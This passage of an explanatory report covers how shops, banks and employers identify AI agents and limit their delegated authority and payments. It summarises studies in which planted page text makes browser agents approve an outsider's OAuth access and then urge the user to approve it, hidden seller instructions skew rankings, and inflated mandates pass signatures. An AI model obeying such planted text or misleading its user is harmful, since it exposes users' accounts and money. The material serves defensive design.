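A company that only reads account information must register with a national regulator. One that starts payments needs a fuller licence and at least €50,000 in initial capital. Both need liability insurance or a comparable guarantee. An approved issuer gives the company a digital certificate that lists the company's name, authorisation number, regulator and permitted services. The company's software presents the certificate when it connects to the bank, and the bank checks it.

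Web Bot Auth lets a shop confirm that a key belongs to a web address, while a PSD2 certificate lets a bank confirm that a key belongs to a company that a regulator has examined and can punish. If the company causes a loss, its insurance may cover the claim.

The licence also restricts the bank, which can't require a contract before granting access and may refuse a licensed company only for objective, documented reasons related to unauthorized or fraudulent access. A budgeting app doesn't have to persuade each bank to accept a competitor. This answers much of the concern about large platforms turning away competing agents, since neither the bank nor the company decides alone who is trustworthy.

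Britain kept a similar system after leaving the EU. The Financial Conduct Authority authorises companies, and Open Banking Limited runs a directory of those companies, their software and their keys. Open Banking Limited grew out of an order by the competition regulator to the nine largest banks. It counted more than 15 million users of the British system in July 2025. The count is good evidence that licensed access can work at a large scale, but not that licensing reduced fraud, because it includes no comparison with similar unlicensed services.

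In the United States, Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act gives people a right to their financial data, and in October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule to put it into effect. Companies would have had to get the customer's consent and promise to limit how they used the data, but they wouldn't have needed a new licence. Banking groups sued immediately, and the Bureau later decided to reconsider the rule. In October 2025, a federal court in Kentucky barred the Bureau from enforcing the rule until it had finished reconsidering it. In the meantime, access depended largely on private contracts. JPMorgan Chase had already reached an agreement in September 2025 under which Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts, would pay for customer data.

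The European model would be harder to apply to shopping agents. Bank licences cover a few well-defined activities, but one agent may buy filters, book a doctor's appointment and apply for a job, and a regulator would have to decide which of these needs a licence. The regulator examines the company, not each request, so a licensed company's agent could still obey a planted instruction. Licences also take time to withdraw, and a bank that checks only the certificate may still admit a company that has lost its licence.

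A shop can use parts of this model without waiting for a law. It can confirm a provider's company registration, require a working emergency contact and ask high-volume providers for proof of insurance. But each shop would have to repeat these checks, so shops will be tempted to leave them to one large intermediary.

### The gatekeeper objection

Cloudflare is the obvious candidate because it helped write the signature standard, checks signatures for the websites on its network and keeps a directory of known bots and agents. Biometric Update reports that the directory has more than 800 entries and receives about 50 applications a week.

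Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports request signing but objects to Cloudflare's approval process. An agent must apply to Cloudflare, meet its policy and exceed a minimum volume of traffic to get the status that many websites trust. Cloudflare removes an agent from its list when the agent's traffic drops off and restores it when the traffic returns. This may be sensible quality control for Cloudflare's customers, but a new agent can't easily attract traffic if websites block it for having too little.

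The IETF anticipated the problem in the WebBotAuthN Working Group's *DRAFT Charter*, which ruled out new "choke points" around the identity of automated clients and called for particular attention to barriers facing new bots. Under the approved charter, which is milder, the group should take care to avoid bottlenecks and should address the effects on the openness of the web.

The protocol is open. A provider needs only a domain and a small file to publish its key, and a shop can check signatures without Cloudflare's help. Browserbase, which hosts browsers for agents, compares an agent's signed identity to a passport, whose value depends on how many partners accept it. Since anyone can create a signed identity, having one won't get an agent into many shops. If most shops use the same company's list to decide which agents to admit, that company controls access in practice, even though the protocol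 doesn't require shops to use its list.

Shops can weaken this control by accepting several registries, drawing on their own experience with an agent, and giving unknown agents small limits that grow over time. But an attacker could register 1,000 domains for about $10,000 and use the starting limit of each one. Chan and colleagues call this a Sybil attack, in which one person creates many false identities. The attack is profitable only if the combined limits are worth more than the domains cost, so shops should keep starting limits low for anything that costs them money.

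Large and small agents also differ in how much privacy they give their users. A million people may use Muse, so a shop learns very little about any of them from its signature. Suppose another customer, Leo, has built an agent for himself and publishes its key on his personal website. The agent's signature identifies him to every site it visits, and two shops could use it to combine their records of his visits. Meunier and Major warn against keys tied to individuals for this reason and suggest identities that represent a company, role or automated service. That advice is of little use to Leo, because he has no company for his agent to represent.

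Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks why we want to identify agents and what identifying them means for the people they act for. The answer should depend on the operation. A shop needs Leo's name and address to deliver his order, but not to show him its catalogue. Fortune (2026) reports that Cloudflare now offers people a permanent web address that they can assign to their agents to identify themselves, under a pseudonym if they prefer. Even a pseudonym can become revealing if an agent uses the same one at every shop for years. Using a different code for each shop would let the shop block a repeat offender without helping it match its records with anyone else's.

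Anonymous tokens could avoid even that code. Cloudflare is developing a protocol called Private Access Control Tokens with Shopify and the makers of Chrome, Edge and Firefox. A website with good reason to believe a visitor is human would issue tokens, and the visitor's browser could present one to another website without revealing who they are. Search Engine Journal's *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* gives no launch date. The tokens could help a shop admit people who browse through agents, but wouldn't help it find the person responsible for a fraudulent order. Someone also still has to decide which websites may issue them.

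Ana's shop can avoid much of this cost by asking for more evidence only when an operation could do more harm.

| What the agent wants to do | Evidence the shop requires |
|---|---|
| Search the public catalogue | None for a few requests, or a signature from any address for a higher limit |
| Use only its builder's own customer account | The builder's sign-in, plus a key registered to that account |
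| Read other customers' orders with their permission | A registered company, a tested emergency contact and signatures that match each customer's token |
| Place orders for other customers | All of that, plus a signed digest, a one-minute expiry and a single-use number |

Under the second row, Leo can use his own agent without forming a company or applying to a registry. The shop already knows him as a customer, and his agent can't act for anyone else. He can give the shop a key that he uses nowhere else, so his signatures there don't link him to his visits to other shops.

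## Granting an agent limited authority

Ana's shop can now tell which provider sent a request, but not what Ana allowed the agent to do. When her agent reordered the filters, the agent provider's software didn't send the shop her $40 limit. To enforce the limit, the shop needs to receive Ana's delegated authority in a form that its code can compare with each call. Delegated authority is the set of actions she has allowed the agent to take, along with any limits on amount, object or time.

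### How Ana's approval becomes a token

OAuth turns an approval into a token in several steps. *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, adapts these steps to MCP, where authorization is optional. At a shop that uses authorization, the first connection works as follows.

1. The agent provider's software calls the shop's MCP server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply lists the scopes the call needs and links to a file about signing in.
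2. The file names the shop's authorization server, the system that signs customers in and issues tokens.
3. The provider identifies itself. Ana's shop requires registration, so the provider already has an identifier. A shop open to any agent could accept a web address where the provider describes its software.
4. The software makes up a random secret and opens the shop's sign-in page in Ana's browser. The link contains a fingerprint of the secret, the scopes the software wants, and the address of the MCP server where it will use the token.
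5. Ana signs in, reads the list of scopes and approves it. The authorization server sends her browser back to the provider with a one-time code.
6. The provider trades the code and the original secret for an access token. A thief who intercepts the code can't trade it, because he doesn't have the secret.
7. The software attaches the token to every call. Each time, the MCP server checks that the token is current, covers the operation and is meant for this server.

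The address in step 4 matters because an agent connects to many services. Suppose a thief runs a recipe site with its own MCP server, and Ana's agent connects to it. The site gets a token that works only there. If it also obtained the shop's token, the rules would forbid it to accept that token or pass it on. The July version also requires the agent's software to check which authorization server sent the one-time code, whenever the reply names one. This makes it harder for a hostile server to trick the software into sending it another server's code.

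If an agent that may only read orders tries to place one, the server replies with the name of the missing scope, and the provider can send Ana back to approve a new token. Under the Model Context Protocol, the software should request its old scopes along with the new one so that it doesn't lose access halfway through a task. As a result, the token tends to gain permissions over time. This process doesn't remove the "place orders" scope after the filters ship, so the shop should make tokens with that scope expire quickly.

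The shop should also keep its published list of scopes short, because the software requests everything on the list when a refusal doesn't specify which scopes are needed.

Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements to authorization in the July version and notes that none introduces a fundamentally new concept. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* concludes that the release candidate still leaves agent identity, delegation, audit and the authorization of each request outside the specification. Tigera sells security software, so it benefits from pointing out gaps, but the specification does leave a shop to decide what "place orders" should permit.

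### Writing the $40 limit into the token

A token with a broad scope such as "orders:write" lets its holder place orders from Ana's account, whether for filters or televisions, until the token expires.

Rich authorization requests, an OAuth standard published as RFC 9396, replace the scope's short label with a structured entry. Each service defines its own entry types and their fields. Ana's shop could define a "purchase" type with fields for the product, quantity and maximum total. Her approval page would then show "one pack of water filters, up to $40 including delivery" instead of "place orders".

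Another standard, token exchange (RFC 8693), lets a program exchange a token it holds for one suited to a different use, through the authorization server. The new token can name Ana as the customer and, in a separate field, her agent as the party acting for her. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the token names only Ana.

Token exchange can also replace the master credential that some MCP servers use to reach their databases. The shop's MCP server could exchange Ana's token for one that works only at the order database and names Ana, her agent and the MCP server. If a bug then made the server request another customer's order, the database could refuse.

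With both standards in use, the token for Ana's order would contain roughly this:

```
Issued by:       the shop's authorization server
Valid at:        the shop's MCP server
Customer:        Ana
Acting for her:  the agent she connected
Expires:         15 minutes after approval
Permission:      place one order
  Product:       the water filter from her last order
  Quantity:      1
  Maximum total: $40, including delivery
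  Deliver to:    her saved address
```

The agent has to read her past orders before it can name the product. It can do this with a separate, longer-lived token, since reading orders does less harm than placing them.

The table compares this token with an "orders: write" token that lasts a day.

| What the agent's software sends | "Orders: write" | Narrow token |
|---|---|---|
| One pack of filters for $38.90 | Accepted | Accepted |
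| Ten packs, after the model misreads the limit as $400 | Accepted | Refused |
| A $40 gift card, after the agent reads a planted review | Accepted | Refused |
| One pack to a stranger's address | Accepted | Refused |
| The same order again that evening | Accepted | Refused |

The narrow token works only if the shop's code checks every field. The shop also has to record that the agent has placed its one order because, as Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out in *Overlaying Governance*, a token's contents stay fixed once the authorization server has issued it.

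In the second row, the model misreads the limit, but the request for permission is correct. The same model may also write that request, and could put $400 in it. Ana would see $400 on the shop's approval page and could reject the request before any money is spent.

MCP's list of underlying standards includes neither RFC 9396 nor RFC 8693. A shop that wants this token must add support for both and persuade agent providers to do the same. The shop could start more easily by asking Ana for a spending limit on its own approval page and storing her answer with its record of the token. The provider could then keep requesting "orders: write" as before, but Ana would have to state her limit twice.

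### Grants from an employer

Approving each connection separately gives Ana control over her own accounts. At the 400-person company with the staff software, ten connected services would require 4,000 approvals, each from an employee who may not know the company's rules. Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, reports that repeated consent prompts were among the biggest complaints from organizations using MCP. An extension that lets an employer make these decisions centrally became stable on 18 June 2026. Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta are among the companies adopting it.

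The extension uses a method called Cross App Access. It depends on the employer's identity provider, the system where staff sign in once for all their work applications. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), a draft for the IETF, describes how an application gets a token using this method.

1. The employee signs in to the agent through the identity provider, which gives the agent a signed statement of who she is.
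2. The agent uses token exchange to trade that statement for a signed grant addressed to one service. The identity provider agrees only if the employer's policy allows it.
3. The agent presents the grant to the service's authorization server, which already trusts this identity provider for sign-in.
4. The service issues its own access token.

The employer decides who may connect, but the service still controls what its tokens permit. Atlassian, which offers the method in a private beta, checks the employer's grant and then issues tokens with its own scopes. In Claude, an administrator authorizes a connector once, and employees get access through their existing groups and roles, according to Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*.

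This removes thousands of prompts that people might have approved without reading. But a role covers a whole job, so it can give an agent more access than its task needs. If the finance team's role includes invoices and email, an agent asked by someone in finance to summarise a meeting may be able to reach both. An administrator's mistake also affects everyone in the group. Employers will probably still find central control safer than 400 people's separate judgments if they enable only the services each group needs. Central control doesn't help Ana, because her shop has no employer to ask.

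### Credentials that start with the user

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a delegation credential that the user issues. It should let a service verify that the caller is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person granted the permissions it claims. The credential contains the agent's identity and properties, its permissions and the contexts in which they apply, and information about the user. Signatures let the service detect changes to the credential. The design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a standard for signing in, so services wouldn't have to replace their systems.

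The credential can also describe what the agent cannot do. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor uses a text-only agent to suggest diagnoses through a telemedicine portal. The portal treats the agent as able to do everything the doctor can, and gives it a record that includes a specialist's video assessment. The agent ignores the video, and the doctor misses the standard warning that the agent didn't use all the information. If the credential had listed the limitation, the portal could have requested a human review.

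A person could also give the same assistant different credentials for work and home. A service could then stop the assistant from filling in a personal form with information from work documents.

The paper's stated contributions are a design, worked examples and a legal analysis, so it doesn't show how many attacks the credential would prevent. The credential's practical advantage over an ordinary token is that the agent can present the same user-set limits to different services. Ana could state once that her agent may buy household supplies for up to $40 an order, and five shops could read that statement. Each shop would still have to decide whether a water filter counts as a household supply.

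### From a plain-language task to a permission

A person or program must translate Ana's sentence into the fields that a service checks. South and colleagues want people to express permissions in ordinary language and software to turn them into access rules that others can audit. This is hard because the software must write the rules before the agent starts, when nobody knows exactly what the task will need. South says that approving a flexible agent in advance conflicts with least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires.

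One way to make the translation easier is to limit which records the agent may touch but leave its actions fairly open. Ibrahim and Li favour this approach because agents come up with actions that no one thought to list. They give the example of an agent that may edit proposals but not budgets.

In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) tested a gateway, a program that checks each call between an agent and its tools. Before the agent begins, the gateway receives a statement of the actions and resources the task permits. Keyword rules written for each domain help produce this statement. The agent can't change it later, even if it follows instructions planted in text it reads.

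The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, so the results did not depend on whether an attack fooled the model. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, such as deleting files, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that manipulated records.

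Of the 18 attacks that still worked, 14 used the same type of action as the user's task. For example, if the task required writing to a calendar, the gateway couldn't distinguish the attacker's calendar entry from the user's. A better language model wouldn't fix this, because the gateway recognised only broad types of action. Ana's shop has the same limit if its narrowest permission is "orders: write".

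The restrictions also blocked legitimate work. With the whole system active, including other checks described below, the average task completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points. The drop was 8.6 points when simulated human approval allowed actions that had been blocked only for lack of approval. A service could reduce the loss by granting narrow permissions at first and requesting more when the agent needs them, but each request gives the user another prompt to answer.

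### When the agent clicks "approve"

As agents spread, South expects people to face thousands of authorization requests and approve them by reflex, though the white paper gives no measurements. If Ana's shop asks her to approve every order, she may stop reading the requests, but if it asks only once a year, she has to approve something broad enough for a year of shopping.

An agent working in a browser can also click the approval button itself. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, tested this in June 2026 with agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, working in a simulated signed-in session. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page, but an outsider had planted a short note there to get the agent to approve a third-party app's access to the user's account. In the other, the user asked the agent to finish setting up a billing system, and the outsider tried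 to have the account's billing events sent to an address he controlled.

The test server recorded each approval or registration, so the results didn't depend on what the agents claimed. With no defence, the outsider succeeded in all 73 attack runs. When the page contained a harmless note instead, none of the 92 runs produced such a request.

The consent screen offered little protection. In all 53 successful consent attacks, the agent gave approval even though the screen displayed a permission code containing the word "privileged". In ten of those attacks, the screen also included an instruction to review the details first.

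Hossen also told Claude Haiku 4.5 explicitly that only the user's task could authorize access, but seven of ten consent attacks succeeded. Only one in ten succeeded on another version of the pages, which labelled the planted note as untrusted and used standard OAuth wording. Developers who test such an instruction on pages with helpful labels may therefore greatly overestimate how well it works.

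Moving the rule to the server worked much better. Before the agent opened any page, the server received a list of the exact grants the user's task authorized. The agents still requested the outsider's grant in all 70 attack runs, sometimes repeatedly, and the server refused every time. It accepted the grant in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it.

The list had to name the account as well as the app. In one test, the user authorized access to one account, but the page requested access to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the wrong account in all five runs, and the server refused each submission. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch in all eight runs and submitted nothing.

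These results are good evidence for having the service do the checking, but they don't show that software can write the list reliably. Hossen supplied the list in some runs. In others, a simple program wrote it, but the program recognized only two sentence patterns and authorized nothing for tasks phrased any other way. A user who had asked the agent to complete "any pending setup" would have to repeat the request with the exact address. A real service would also need to know that an agent was operating the browser, and to receive the list through a channel that web pages can't alter.

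The 73 out of 73 isn't a general success rate either, because each main scenario used one planted note and the test service never asked for a second confirmation. On the labelled version of the pages, an older OpenAI model approved access in only four of ten runs, compared with ten of ten for Claude Haiku 4.5.

At Ana's shop, an agent working in her browser could approve a stranger's agent, giving the stranger a token that outlasts the browser session. The shop could require Ana to confirm each new agent on her phone, where the first agent isn't running. Hossen didn't test this, and one result suggests that it wouldn't be enough. In 49 of the 53 consent attacks that the server refused, the agent's final answer told the user to approve the access. The phone prompt should therefore state, in the shop's words, which company is asking for access and what it could do, so that Ana doesn't have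 to rely on her agent's summary.

### Permitted actions that cause harm together

Suppose an assistant at the 400-person company has two reasonable permissions, to read confidential files and to send email. If planted text makes it read the payroll file and email it to an outsider, each call is within its permissions.

Muruaga's "composition closure" is a rule against using certain types of action together in one session. An administrator lists the forbidden pairs, and the gateway records each type of action the agent uses. The gateway blocks any action whose type forms a forbidden pair with a type already used. If "read confidential files" and "send external email" are a forbidden pair, the agent can do either one in a session, but not both.

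The gateway prevents the forbidden outcome because the agent can cause it only by using both halves of a forbidden pair. Once the first half is in E, the gateway refuses the second. This holds only if, for every outcome the company wants to prevent, X includes a pair that the outcome requires. The gateway must also check calls one at a time, so that simultaneous calls can't both pass.

An agent might copy a confidential file into a new document and then send that document to a colleague without using any forbidden pair. To prevent this, the gateway can also block ordered sequences of three or more types. A rule of this kind stopped the attack in Muruaga's tests.

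The rule blocked all 544 data-stealing cases in InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. In the AgentDojo tests, 75% to 100% of attempts to send out data or money succeeded without the gateway, depending on the kind of attack, and none succeeded with it. But removing one pair from the list let 39.9% of InjecAgent's data-stealing attacks succeed. Muruaga wrote the lists for these simulated domains, so the zero success rates measure how well the gateway enforces a list, not how likely an administrator is to think of every pair.

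The same benchmark has 510 attacks that do direct harm, and 60.4% of them still succeeded. Each successful attack needed only one permitted action, so forbidding combinations of actions could not stop it. To stop these attacks, the company needs limits on inputs, such as a maximum payment.

Some legitimate tasks require a forbidden pair of actions. An employee may ask the assistant to read a confidential contract and email it to the company's lawyer. Muruaga allows a pair to be removed from the list before the session begins, based on the declared task, but an attacker could then exploit that exception to send the contract elsewhere. To prevent this, the company would also have to restrict the recipients.

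Composition closure also wouldn't protect the colleague whose medical treatment an agent guessed, because managers need the same combination of reads. And it works only where all the relevant calls pass through one gateway. An employer can route its agents through a single gateway, but Ana's shop sees only what her agent does at the shop.

### Passing authority to a second agent

Agents increasingly give parts of a task to other agents. Ana's agent might do the research and pass the purchase to a second agent that specialises in placing orders. The simplest way to do this is for the first agent to hand over its token, but then the second agent can do everything the first could, and the shop can't tell them apart. If the shop requires signatures that match the token, the second agent can't use the first agent's token and has to get its own.

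Token exchange can give the second agent its own token and record the handover. The new token names Ana, identifies the second agent as the current actor, and lists Ana's agent as the previous one. A token can also list in advance the parties allowed to act for her. But as Muruaga notes, the standard doesn't define how permissions should shrink with each handover. It treats earlier agents only as information, so the shop decides what to allow based on the token's main permissions and the current actor.

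In Muruaga's model, a receiving agent gets only the permissions that the previous agent held and that its own role also allows. Writing R for resources, A for actions, D for kinds of data and X for forbidden combinations, the result of combining two sets of permissions is

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The intersection of two sets (∩) contains only what is in both, and their union (∪) contains everything in either. Combining the sets this way therefore never adds a permission or removes a prohibition. The table applies this to Ana's order and adds a spending limit, where the lower figure applies.

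| | Ana's agent | Role of the ordering agent | What the ordering agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Search, read orders, place an order | Place an order, open a return | Place an order |
| Products | Water filters | Anything in the shop | Water filters |
| Spending limit | $40 | $100 | $40 |
| Forbidden | Changing the address | Buying gift cards | Both |

The gateway or authorization server has to do this calculation, since a hijacked agent might claim more authority than it was given. If the ordering agent later follows a planted instruction, it still can't spend more than Ana allowed or read her past orders.

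Muruaga ran 99 test scenarios with two to eight handovers or agents in the chain. The gateway gave the expected answer in all of them, allowing 23 and refusing 76. These tests check that the software follows its own rules, but they provide little evidence about whether real roles are narrow enough. The rules also don't force permissions to shrink along the chain, so if every agent's role permits everything, the last agent has as much authority as the first.

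When several people share one agent, it can be unclear whose authority the agent is using, even without a handover. Suppose a team adds an agent to its chat channel, and only the manager may see salaries. If a junior colleague asks about the budget, the agent might use the manager's access to answer. According to South, no popular protocol supports agents that act for a group. The company could give the agent only the permissions that everyone in the channel has, but then the agent couldn't help the manager with salaries there.

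### Limits on totals

Suppose Ana now allows her agent to spend up to $100 a month at the shop. A token that limits each order to $40 doesn't enforce this, because the agent could place ten orders. The shop has to keep a running total.

The shop should attach the spending total to Ana's permission for this agent, not to a token, because otherwise the total would return to zero whenever the provider renewed the token. The shop also has to reserve the money before accepting each order, so that simultaneous orders can't together exceed the limit, and release it if the order fails. Suppose Ana has $50 left and her agent lets two other agents spend it, each with its own token. They could spend $100 between them unless the shop counts both agents' orders toward the same total.

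Muruaga's gateway keeps running totals of this kind, and in one test it stopped a third transfer when the limit was two. But its records cover only one session. When Muruaga split an attack across two sessions, with the agent reading data in the first and sending it in the second, the gateway allowed it. Keeping the records for longer would prevent this, but it could also block legitimate work. For example, an employee who read a confidential file in March might be unable to email a customer in June, so the company would have to decide how long past actions should count.

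A spending limit across several services is harder to enforce because none of them sees what the agent spends at the others. If Ana wants to spend at most $100 a month and her agent uses three shops, each shop can enforce a $100 limit and the agent can still spend $300. The agent provider sees all the orders, but she may need protection from the provider itself. Her card issuer could enforce the total, although it may see only the amount and the shop, not what the agent bought. A purchase mandate, a signed record of what she allowed the agent to buy, could give each shop the terms but wouldn't by itself show what the other shops had already charged.

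It is unclear how the company with the staff software could set the aggregation bounds that Surapani and colleagues call for, because there is no obvious unit for totaling information. The company would have to predict what someone could infer by combining each new answer with all the earlier ones, including answers from services it doesn't run.

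## Confirming purchases and deciding who bears a loss

The shop accepts the token for Ana's filters as proof that she approved the order, but her card issuer never sees it. If she disputes the charge three weeks later, the issuer has to work out what she allowed. The shop can offer its record of the token, but because the shop also issued the token, that record is weak evidence against a customer who denies agreeing to the order.

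A purchase is also harder to undo than a search. By the time Ana complains, the shop has paid a courier and she may have opened the box. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* describes how each party can tell a plausible story. The shop filled an order it thought it could trust, the payment company approved a charge that came through a valid channel, the agent provider points to its settings, and the customer insists she never meant to allow the purchase.

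The parties can disagree about whether a purchase was authorized even if none of them is lying. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* gives the example of a consumer who asks an assistant for the best deal on running shoes and receives a pair she would never have chosen. Nobody stole anything, but it is unclear from her request whether she authorized that pair.

### What Ana signs and who receives it

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and designed it around mandates, the signed records of what a user allowed an agent to buy. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, has two kinds. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. (Some descriptions still use the older names: Intent, Cart and Payment Mandate.)

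Either kind of mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a future purchase, while a closed mandate authorizes one finished basket.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker. Ana therefore gives her approval on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model, such as a phone wallet. Suppose she approves the filters in advance and then goes to work.

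1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate with the shop's name, the product number and a quantity of one. It also drafts an open payment mandate with the payee, her card and a maximum of $40.
2. The trusted surface shows her both drafts. She approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them. Both contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
3. The agent fills a basket at the shop. The shop signs a statement of its contents and total.
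4. The agent writes closed mandates for that basket and signs them with its own key. Both contain a fingerprint of the shop's signed statement, so neither one works for a different basket.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, the company that supplies her card details. The credential provider compares the amount, payee and card with her conditions and issues a payment token. It may also pass the payment mandate to the card network.
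6. The agent sends the payment token and the checkout mandates to the shop. The shop compares the basket with her conditions and asks its payment processor to charge the card.
7. The processor checks that the payment token belongs to this basket. The shop and the processor then return signed receipts.

If Ana stays to watch, there are no open mandates. She sees the finished basket on the trusted surface and approves the closed mandates herself.

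The card network learns the payee, the amount, the card and the fingerprint of the basket, but not what the buyer bought. This protects the buyer's privacy but means that only the shop checks the products before the sale. In a dispute, someone can use the fingerprint to match the two mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* doesn't cover how long companies must keep the mandates or how an issuer would obtain them.

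In one of the two arrangements that AP2 describes, the agent provider signs for Ana after its app collects her approval, so the signature doesn't come from a key of her own. The mandate then proves that the provider vouched for her consent, which is much less useful if her dispute is with the provider.

### Three orders under a $40 limit

The table shows what happens to three orders, depending on when Ana gives her approval.

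| Order | Ana approved conditions in advance | Ana approves the finished basket |
|---|---|---|
| The right filters for $38.90 | Goes through | Goes through |
| The right filters for $55 | The credential provider refuses | Goes through unless she notices the total |
| The wrong filters for $36 | The shop refuses only if the mandate lists the right product number | Goes through unless she notices the product |

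The $55 order is the easiest to stop because anyone who checks it can see that it exceeds the signed $40 limit. When Ana approves the finished basket, however, there is no signed limit, so the only safeguard is that she reads the total.

The wrong filters are harder to catch because the agent drafts the list of acceptable products. Suppose Ana's jug takes model A and the agent looks up model B. The open mandate lists model B, Ana reads "water filter, one pack" and approves, and every later check passes. The agent could also omit the list, because AP2 makes each condition optional. Even the right product number doesn't guarantee that the package contains the right product. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) points out that AP2 doesn't specify whether the product in the order matches the one that arrives.

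A mistake in the draft can also defeat the price limit. AP2's documentation defines the maximum for a purchase as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples contains 100.50. If one company's software writes $40 as 4000 and another's reads that number as dollars, Ana's limit becomes $4,000. Before they accept any mandates, the shop and its payment partners should test with a real order that their systems use the same unit.

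If a shop can't tell whether a basket meets the conditions, it can return an error that sends the agent back to Ana for direct approval.

An agent might also pay twice with the same mandate. AP2 forbids agents to use an open mandate for overlapping purchases, but it allows payment companies to reject them without requiring it, so prevention depends largely on the agent provider's code. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) tested tying each mandate to the context of its transaction and accepting each mandate only once. These remedies fixed different failures, so a service needs both. According to *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), the added delay was about 3.8 milliseconds, which no shopper would notice.

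### Other protocols and the card networks

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) defines how an agent browses and fills a basket, which AP2 does not. It sends the checkout mandate in a dedicated field and the payment mandate as the credential for the chosen payment method. UCP requires the checkout mandate to contain the shop's whole signed checkout, so the agent's side can't later claim to have approved different terms.

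The Agentic Commerce Protocol organises a sale as a session that the agent creates, updates and then completes or cancels. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* notes that neither this protocol nor AP2 specifies what information a person needs before approving a purchase. A shop that adopts either protocol still has to design a good approval screen.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay use the signed requests described earlier to help shops recognise agents registered with the network. Recognising an agent doesn't show what its user wanted, so both networks have added a way to show that too.

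Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* reports that Visa requires a company that lets people pay through agents to register, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that reflect that instruction, and keep records of each transaction.

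Mastercard's Verifiable Intent produces proof of what the user authorized. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* describes it as support for resolving disputes, not for preventing bad purchases. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets sign-in standards, says it complements AP2, since AP2 standardizes how people define and communicate consent and Verifiable Intent standardizes how that consent becomes evidence. The FIDO Alliance is basing shared specifications on contributions from Google and Mastercard. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that writes them, so a common format seems more likely than three competing ones.

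American Express published its own framework, Intent Intelligence, on 13 October 2026. According to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), the customer approves a record of the instruction, including limits such as the merchant and maximum budget. The agent exchanges proof of that approval for a payment credential that replaces the card number. Before the agent buys anything, the issuer therefore knows what the customer approved, and it can compare the purchase with that approval. American Express said the framework had no live integrations yet.

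### What security tests have found

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) built a working AP2 shop from four agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used the older version of the protocol, with the user present, and always asked for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten trials without an attack, the shopping agent recommended sensible products. In ten more trials, a seller hid an instruction in a product description, and the agent ranked that seller's product first every time. Six of these rankings clearly contradicted the user's preferences.

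In the final ten trials, a malicious user tried to get other customers' stored details. The system revealed them twice and made partial attempts to retrieve them three more times. In one failure, it accepted an identity the user had simply typed in. An object-level check outside the model would have prevented this.

Thirty trials with one request and a 2025 model are a poor guide to how often today's agents would fail. Ranking the shoes first also didn't complete a purchase, since the user still had to approve the cart. But the finding about signatures doesn't depend on the model. The manipulation happened before anyone signed, so every mandate was valid.

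In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) examined version 0.2. No complete public deployment existed, so they built their own and arranged its agents and tools in five ways. They catalogued 48 threats, rated eight high in at least one arrangement, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight.

In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera for at most $50. The seller claims in its terms that the checkout may need authorization for up to $80, so the agent drafts a mandate with an $80 maximum and no limit on who receives the money. The trusted surface displays the maximum, the lack of a recipient limit and the seller's explanation, and the user approves. The seller then charges $80, and every signature is valid. The planted text worked only because a careless software update had loosened the agent's rule for spotting differences between a user's request and the mandate.

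In another attack, a fraudster with a stolen card number had his own agent report that the cardholder had already passed an extra identity check. Nobody had signed the report, but the payment companies believed it and skipped the check. Aviv and colleagues recommend accepting such reports only when an authorized source has signed them.

Eight outside experts rated a sample of the threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the original severity band. This is good evidence that people can apply the scoring method consistently, but it doesn't show how often criminals would use the attacks. The researchers also wrote a scanner that looks for these weaknesses in a company's code. With all its methods on, it found 14 of the 18 threats they tested. All four it missed belonged to the family in which the mandate stops matching what the user wanted, so a clean scan is least reassuring about that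 family, which signatures also miss.

*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) covered four protocols, including AP2 and the Agentic Commerce Protocol. It concluded that security depends on keeping the authorization, payment and service consistent across every party and stage. For example, a shop could receive a genuine mandate and a genuine payment token that belong to different baskets, and it would catch the mismatch only by comparing them.

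### When to ask Ana again

Since frequent prompts invite reflexive approval, Ana's shop should save its questions for orders that depart from what she signed or would be expensive to reverse. The shop might ask again in these cases:

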